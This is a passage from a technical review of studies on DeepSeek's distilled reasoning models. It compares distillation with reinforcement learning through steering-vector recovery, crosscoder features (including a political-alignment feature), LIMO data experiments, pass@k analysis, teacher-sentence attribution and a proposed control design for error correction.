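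| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1 to 95.8 | 67.5 |

Venhoff and colleagues report average recoveries of about 76 per cent for the models trained with reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for the distilled ones. The four distilled pairs in their table average 8.5 per cent, but the figure of 11 fits if QwQ-32B is included. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new abilities or changes existing ones. The title of their paper therefore describes the ORZ models better than DeepSeek's distilled ones.

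The 32B comparison is the strongest evidence for this difference, because all three reasoning models have the same parent and similar final scores. The 1.5B comparison is weaker because the distilled model has a maths-specialised parent, the ORZ model has a general one, and their MATH-500 scores are almost 35 points apart.

Some of the high recovery for the ORZ models could come from teaching the parents to present an answer. At 0.5B, about 30 per cent of the steering used a category for stating the final answer. The 32B parent scored 69.4 on GSM8K, lower than the smaller 14B parent's 77.3, which suggests that it sometimes failed to properly answer problems it could solve. By contrast, most of the steering for the distilled 14B model used a category for restating the question, which is less likely to improve accuracy. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled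 models could reflect a weakness in their method.

The distilled 1.5B model's score of 93.4 on MATH-500 is also questionable, because it was obtained with a limit of 2,048 tokens, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9 with a limit of 32,768. Using the lower score would raise the recovery on this benchmark only from about 6 to 9 per cent, so the main result would hardly change.

Steering recovered about a fifth of the gap for the two larger Qwen parents and none for Llama, so the results do not show that existing ability was equally available in Qwen and Llama. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since larger models may already have learned more ways to reason. It could equally reflect the model family, because the study includes only one Llama pair. Steering also recovered nothing for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which suggests that specialised mathematical pretraining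 is not enough to make a small parent steerable in this way.

Ward and colleagues' result is compatible with this, since it is evidence that Llama had a related representation but not an ability that steering can bring out.

The higher recovery in Qwen also doesn't necessarily mean that general pretraining teaches reasoning, because Qwen's pretraining data included mathematics written by a model that had gone through reinforcement learning. The parents may have learned some reasoning habits from that text. All four ORZ models also have Qwen parents, so their high recovery is evidence about reinforcement learning on Qwen, and the random-reward experiments showed that Qwen can respond to such training differently from Llama. Applying the method to a Llama base model trained with reinforcement learning would help separate the two explanations.

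### A political feature in a later DeepSeek model

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a DeepSeek distilled model that is not one of the original six, with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. They used a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. For these features, the crosscoder fixes the other model's output vector at zero, so the researchers do not have to infer from a relative-norm score which model a feature belongs to.

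The DeepSeek model had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced answers that resembled propaganda, and weakening it removed censorship. A similar feature appeared in Qwen3-8B when that model was compared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The similarity suggests that the feature could have come from the Qwen base model, but does not establish this, because Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's model were each trained further from that same base. The feature could have been in the base already, or the two companies could have added it separately in later training. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about its origin. Their comparison with GPT-OSS-20B cannot show where it came from, because the two models differ in both pretraining and all later training.

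The simplest test would be to look for the feature in Qwen3 8B Base. If steering the base model in the same direction has the same effect, the feature probably predates DeepSeek's training. Finding a similar feature in the distilled Llama 8B model but not in Llama-3.1-8B would instead suggest that the feature came from DeepSeek's data, although DeepSeek made the distilled Qwen3 model later and with different samples.

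### How substitute text affects the features found

Researchers do not have DeepSeek's 800k distillation samples, so they look for distillation's effects in other text. The choice of text matters because crosscoders and adapters have a limited number of features. If a feature is active on a share p of tokens and reduces the error on those tokens by an average of g, it reduces the average error over all tokens by p × g. Training therefore tends to leave out features that are rarely useful on the chosen text, even if they were important in DeepSeek's data.

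Hu and colleagues trained their adapters on 50,000 answers from QwQ-32B, of which 71 per cent concerned mathematics, 21 per cent code and 8 per cent science. None involved writing, role-play or general conversation, which together make up 22 per cent of DeepSeek's samples. The adapters are therefore likely to miss changes in how the model refuses requests or describes itself. A broader mix of text might also have lowered the share of features that GPT-5-mini assigned to technical subjects, which was 37 per cent.

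In their control, which fully retrained the feed-forward blocks on QwQ's answers, the model still chose a different next token from the distilled model 8.5 per cent of the time. The best adapter did only slightly worse, at 9.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the remaining error comes mainly from the different training data, though the amount of training could also matter, since 380 million tokens is less than a tenth of one pass through DeepSeek's set.

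Baek and Tegmark used text closer to DeepSeek's, with 200 million tokens of R1's reasoning about mathematics, science and code, and 200 million of general text. The reasoning half contained many examples of R1's habits, which made self-correction features easier to find. The general half was not written as conversation with an assistant, so it was less likely to reveal changes in chat behaviour.

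Jiralerspong and Bricken, by contrast, trained their crosscoder on equal amounts of web text and chat conversations, and the features they highlight concern politics, identity and copyright. The crosscoder was unlikely to learn self-correction features from that text, so their absence from the highlighted features does not show that the later DeepSeek model lacks them.

Limits on answer length can also exclude features. Venhoff and colleagues trained their steering vectors on answers of at most 2,048 tokens, while DeepSeek's mathematics samples average 6,094. The vectors may therefore work less well for behaviour that appears late in a solution, such as a final check, and this could lower the recovery for distilled models.

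Ward and colleagues avoided a mismatch in writing style by having the distilled model generate the text. This text is probably the best substitute available when studying what the model does, but the results still depend on the prompts. A study of distillation as a whole would need prompts in both Chinese and English that cover DeepSeek's five domains, including the general one, in roughly DeepSeek's proportions.

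## Experiments that hold the data or the parent fixed

The choice of parent can matter as much as the choice of training data. In one experiment, two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on the same 817 worked solutions finished 47 points apart on AIME 2024, and most of that gap arose during training. Experiments like this vary the parent, the data or the training method while holding the other two as constant as possible. They can separate causes that are combined in the score difference between a base model and its distill, although some other difference remains in each experiment.

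### Same data, different parents

Suppose a researcher trains two parents, P₁ and P₂, on the same data to make D₁ and D₂. The gap between the results is

Y(D₁) − Y(D₂) = [Y(P₁) − Y(P₂)] + [(Y(D₁) − Y(P₁)) − (Y(D₂) − Y(P₂))].

The first bracket is P₁'s head start, and the second is how much more P₁ gained from the data. Both are effects of the parent, but only the second measures how well the parent learns from reasoning examples.

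*LIMO* (2025) tests whether a model with enough mathematical knowledge from pretraining needs only a few good examples to start reasoning at length. It fine-tunes Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture and size, on the same 817 problems and solutions.

| Score after training, % | Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 57.1 | 47.1 |
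| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 94.8 | 34.4 |

Before training, Qwen2.5 scored 16.5 on AIME 2024. The text gives no starting score for Qwen1.5, but it cannot have been below zero, so Qwen2.5 started at most 16.5 points ahead. Qwen2.5 then gained 40.6 points, and Qwen1.5 gained at most 10. At least 30.6 points of the final 47.1-point gap, or 65 per cent, therefore come from Qwen2.5 gaining more from the same examples.

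MATH-500 allows no such bound. Qwen2.5 started at 79.4 there, so if Qwen1.5 started below 45.0, training narrowed the gap instead of widening it.

*LIMO* credits the difference to Qwen2.5's richer pretraining. That is plausible, but the style of the examples may also have been easier for Qwen2.5 to learn, because the pool of candidate solutions included some by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The two models' chat training also differs, and Qwen1.5 is older, so its training data was less likely to include AIME 2024 problems. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version of the dataset took its solutions from R1, DeepSeek's distilled 32B model and QwQ-32B. Repeating the comparison with that version would only partly fix the style problem, because the last two models descend from Qwen2.5-32B.

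The parent's family can determine whether training helps. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports training Qwen and Llama models on the same 6,000 mathematics samples with solutions from QwQ. Qwen2.5-32B reached 46.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 91.9 on MATH-500, about level with QwQ-32B-Preview. The Llama models got worse on every benchmark except GSM8K. Solutions from R1 transferred better, which suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between the Llama students and QwQ, a Qwen model.

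Sharing a model family with the teacher does not guarantee that a student benefits from distillation, however. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) distilled QwQ-32B-Preview into the 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 instruct models. Both then wrote much longer solutions with more advanced-looking reasoning, but scored lower on MATH and AIME 2024 than before. The comparison was with each student's actual parent, so this was a real loss of accuracy. A student can evidently learn to write long reasoning without becoming more accurate.

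If the effect of the data depends on the parent, neither has a single effect that holds everywhere. For parent i and teacher j, one can write the score after training as

Yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ and bⱼ are the average effects of the parent and the teacher, and cᵢⱼ is how well that particular pair fits. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) has the right design for separating these terms. Its researchers had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 problems and trained five students on each set of solutions, making 55 pairs. They found that results varied significantly from pair to pair, and concluded that the data has to suit the student. DeepSeek's six models share one dataset, so nobody can tell from them whether a parent is good in general or just a good match for R1.

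Comparisons of model families can be confounded even when the students share a dataset. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), the default training data is one set of correct solutions by Qwen3-4B, and the students are four Qwen3 base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama student is the only instruct model, and the teacher is a Qwen model. A difference between the Llama and Qwen students could therefore come from the model family, the instruction tuning, or whether the student and teacher share a family.

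The cleanest test of how the parent affects DeepSeek's 7B model would train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical solutions. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) does part of this by training all four of DeepSeek's Qwen parents, plus Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two public datasets. But its two 7B models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, differ in both mathematical pretraining and instruction tuning, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either.

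### Same parent, different data

*LIMO* also reports training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on two much larger datasets. One was a 100,000-problem sample of NuminaMath, whose solutions are step-by-step but not in R1's style. The other was OpenThoughts-114k, which contains R1's solutions to problems in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes the open-data project that produced it.

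| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 | 58.3 |
| LIMO, 817 examples | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 | 72.8 |

Changing the data moved the AIME score by up to 50.6 points, slightly more than changing the parent did. The NuminaMath result also shows that fine-tuning on many mathematics solutions can make a good model worse.

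LIMO's lead over OpenThoughts may partly reflect how the researchers tested the models. LIMO leads by an average of 6.6 points on the three smallest benchmarks, where they averaged 16 random samples per problem, and by 18.0 on the other seven, where they used greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token). *DeepSeek-R1* reports that greedy decoding makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves more. When the LIMO model's answers ended in repetition, the researchers extracted the most likely final answer, and they mention doing this only for LIMO. If they did not do the same for the OpenThoughts model, its scores are too low.

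The choice of training questions affects scores even when the parent and teacher stay the same. The same researchers had R1 solve three sets of 500 problems and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each set of solutions. Training on past AIME problems instead of easy MATH problems raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points, to 51.5. DeepSeek's undisclosed choice of questions could therefore account for a good part of a distilled model's gain.

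OpenR1-Distill-7B, Hugging Face's open replication, is the nearest public counterpart to DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. Both have the same parent, apart from the change to its position encoding, so comparing them is a direct way to find out how much depends on DeepSeek's private data. If their scores are close, open data can reproduce the performance, but the models might still work differently inside.

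Models with similar MATH-500 scores can still differ substantially. LIMO scored 94.8 on MATH-500 and DeepSeek's distilled 32B model scored 94.3, although LIMO started from an instruct model and used about a thousandth as many examples. On AIME 2024, their scores are 15.5 points apart. Hu and colleagues also found that removing the features behind hesitation halved the length of the 7B model's answers without lowering its MATH-500 accuracy. Before using a replica to study DeepSeek's model, a researcher should check that both models have the feature in question and that switching it off has the same effect in each.

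### Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B

DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science questions, then compared the result with its distilled 32B model, which has the same parent.

| Benchmark | After reinforcement learning | After distillation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 25.6 |
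| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 23.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 17.0 |

Distillation beats reinforcement learning on every benchmark compared, but by very different margins. Venhoff and colleagues measured the parent at about 61 on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning raised that score by roughly 31 points and distillation by 33, so the parent could make most of the gain on this benchmark without a teacher. On AIME 2024, distillation leads by the equivalent of nearly eight of the 30 problems.

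The number of training responses does not explain the result. Reinforcement learning used about 5.1 million responses (10,000 steps at 512 per step), while distillation used between 1.6 and 2.4 million (two to three passes through the 800k set). The distilled model learned from a much stronger model's filtered responses, while the reinforcement learning model learned only from its own attempts.

*DeepSeek-R1* draws the practical conclusion that distilling a stronger model works better for small models than large-scale reinforcement learning. The test is less clear as a comparison of methods, because the two runs also differ in their teacher, their questions and the general data in the 800k set. To separate the method from the teacher, DeepSeek could fine-tune a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B on correct answers from the model it had trained by reinforcement learning. If the copy also scored about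 47 on AIME 2024, the distilled model's 25.6-point lead would be due to R1's better solutions and the broader data, not to fine-tuning itself.

### A parent from before public reasoning models

Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, the same month as OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model. A parent may therefore have already been trained on text from reasoning models, and later training might only have brought out reasoning behavior learned from that text. To rule this out, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning for about 10,000 steps on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Qwen had released in August 2024.

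| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 22.3 | 18.1 |
| Difference | +14.4 | +13.5 |

The model improved without having seen any public reasoning model's output, so such text is not necessary for reinforcement learning to work. Its parent also had not been trained on mathematics written by a model trained with reinforcement learning, which Qwen added only for Qwen2.5-Math. The differences were similar in the two years, which is evidence that memorised AIME 2024 problems were not the main cause, although the comparison is with an instruct sibling rather than the parent.

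The control does not remove Qwen2-Math-7B's mathematical pretraining, which may have been essential. DeepSeek says its early attempts at reinforcement learning on an unnamed 7B model and a 16B model did not meaningfully improve AIME results, because the models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. Mathematical pretraining could explain why the later run succeeded, but so could a better training recipe.

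The result concerns reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek reports no distilled version of Qwen2-Math-7B. Training that model on open R1 solutions would apply the same control to distillation.

### What the parent can solve in many attempts

A low average score may mean that a model cannot solve a problem, or only that it rarely does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to distinguish the two with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

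pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, its pass@256 on that problem is 92 per cent. At large k, pass@k therefore shows which problems a model can solve, even if it does so unreliably.

Across several model families, models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models at k = 1 but fell behind at large k. On MinervaMath, for example, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training helps a model find solutions more reliably but adds few it could not find before.

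The distilled 7B model's curve, by contrast, stayed clearly above that of its true parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. They infer that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns and so takes the student beyond its parent's limits. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues, who steered the parent models and could recover much more of the gain from reinforcement learning than of the gain from distillation.

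The comparison has several weaknesses:

- It allows 16,384 tokens per attempt, four times the length of text in the parent's mathematical pretraining. Counting attempts also favours the model that writes more. If the distilled model writes eight times as much per attempt, the same number of tokens buys the parent 256 attempts and the distilled model 32.
- The base models got no worked examples. A poor prompt matters less at large k, but it still matters on hard problems. If it cuts the success rate from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, pass@256 falls from 40 to 23 per cent.
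- Lucky guesses add up. A program that picked AIME answers at random from 0 to 999 would have a pass@256 of 23 per cent and a pass@1,024 of 64 per cent.

Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading a base model's solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 problems it solved. They found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing tends to bring all models' pass@k curves together at large k, so it is unlikely to have created the distilled model's lead.

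Researchers disagree more about what the lead consists of. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compares a base model, DeepSeek's distilled version and a new distilled model trained only on questions that the base model could already answer in some attempts. This training gives the third model R1-style reasoning but little new mathematical knowledge. The researchers conclude that distillation extends what a model can do by adding knowledge, not new patterns of reasoning. If they are right, some of the gain that studies credit to reasoning comes from added mathematical knowledge.

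Restricting the training data to questions the base model can already answer removes hard problems as well as new knowledge, because those questions are easier than average. The third model may therefore have seen few problems that needed long reasoning. A complementary test would train the parent on short solutions to the hard questions, which would supply the knowledge without the long reasoning.

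The limit that Yue and colleagues found for reinforcement learning is also disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum. If so, the limit would apply only to particular training recipes, and reinforcement learning would differ from distillation only in degree.

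### Tracing sentences to the teacher or the student

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, try to find the source of each sentence in a distilled model's answer. They have the distilled model answer a question and feed the answer to three models: the distilled model, its teacher and the original student. For each sentence, they calculate how probable each model finds it, given everything before it. With n tokens of probability p₁ to pₙ, the sentence's score is the geometric mean,

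p = exp((1/n) Σₖ log pₖ).

This gives scores for the student (p_S), the teacher (p_T) and the distilled model (p_D). Two thresholds, α and β, then determine the label. The examples below are invented, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1.

| p_S | p_T | p_D | Label | Rule, applied in this order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | Shared | All three scores are within α of each other |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Teacher | p_T exceeds p_S by more than β |
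| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Student | p_S exceeds p_T by more than β |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.70 | Boosted | p_S and p_T are close, but distillation changed the probability |

Liu and colleagues applied this to DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, the later Qwen3-based 8B model and the second LIMO model, using AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 per cent on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the model analyses the question and plans. In the 7B and 8B models, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers and boosted sentences in wrong ones.

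An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the importance of teacher sentences. When a teacher had given several responses to a question, they trained on the one with the most teacher sentences. This raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over choosing a response at random, with the parent, questions, teacher and number of examples held fixed. It also worked better than choosing the longest response.

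The method measures resemblance, though, and a sentence can resemble the teacher's writing without coming from the teacher. Any strong chat model might assign the same sentence a higher probability than a base model does. Adding a fourth model that played no part in the training, such as a large Llama instruct model, would test this. If it produced many of the same "teacher" labels, those labels would partly reflect ordinary chat training.

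For the 7B model, the labels are least reliable late in an answer, where the text exceeds the parent's trained length and the parent's low probabilities could cause sentences to be mislabeled as the teacher's. The preceding text can also cause the opposite error. After several pages in R1's style, the parent may assign high probability to more of the same, so a sentence can appear to come from the student even though the student would never have started writing that way.

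Averaging over a sentence can hide a disagreement about the token that matters most. Suppose the teacher gives every token in a 40-token sentence a probability of 0.9, and the student gives 39 of them the same probability but the decisive one only 0.01. The sentence scores 0.90 under the teacher and 0.80 under the student. The difference is just under the 0.1 needed to count the sentence as the teacher's.

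The teacher is also mismatched, because the checkpoint that wrote DeepSeek's reasoning samples is not public and researchers have to use the finished R1, which had more training. The link with correct answers may come from question difficulty, if easy questions both lead to more teacher-like sentences and are answered correctly more often. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would rule out that explanation.

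### A worked design

To test whether training on long reasoning taught DeepSeek's distilled 7B model to correct its own mistakes, a researcher can measure the share of planted errors that a model corrects. The researcher writes partial solutions in a neutral style, each well under 4,000 tokens and containing one mistake, and has every model continue them. Base models can do this without a chat prompt, which avoids much of the trouble with formats.

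| Comparison | Models or data | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Effects of architecture and pretraining that both models share | Reasoning traces, chat format and general data together |
| Instruct comparator | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | The possibility that only DeepSeek's training produces the behaviour | Differences between Qwen's and DeepSeek's tuning |
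| Second family | Distilled Llama 8B and Llama-3.1-8B | Explanations that apply only to Qwen | Anything DeepSeek's data did to both families |
| New benchmark | Problems published after January 2025 | Memory of the test problems | Differences in difficulty between old and new problems |
| Open-data replica | The same parent trained on public R1 solutions | Dependence on DeepSeek's private samples | Differences between the public and private data |

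If the instruct model trained from the same base model corrects nearly as many errors as the distilled model, long reasoning is not needed to explain the error correction.

The Llama pair suits the second test because its parent had no concentrated mathematical pretraining. Including it matters because Qwen can be unusually easy to improve through training. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning with very small updates, reaching the same performance required changing about a tenth as many parameters in Qwen models as in Llama models.

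The replica is the only part that requires training, and it is most useful with a control. The researcher makes the replica, R, by training one copy of the parent on open R1 solutions. The control, C, is a second copy trained on the same questions, chat format and general data, but with short solutions. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* raised the rotary base to 1,000,000 before training the two maths-specialised parents on long solutions. R and C should both have this change, and the altered parent is also worth testing before training, in case the change alone affects Y.

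The original difference then splits into three parts:

Y(D) − Y(P) = [Y(D) − Y(R)] + [Y(R) − Y(C)] + [Y(C) − Y(P)].

In an invented example, the parent corrects 12 per cent of the errors, C corrects 22, R corrects 45 and DeepSeek's model corrects 50. Of the 38-point difference between the parent and DeepSeek's model, 10 points come from the chat format, general data and short solutions. Another 23 come from replacing short solutions with long ones, and only these support the claim. The last 5 come from differences between the replica's training and DeepSeek's. If Y is the strength of an internal feature instead, the difference can be split the same way, provided the researcher measures the same feature in all four models.

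DeepSeek released only one training run of each model, so the 5-point remainder could be due to chance. Training R three times with different random seeds would show how much Y varies with the seed alone. If the three replicas differ from each other by 5 points, the gap between them and DeepSeek's model is not evidence that DeepSeek's private data made a difference.
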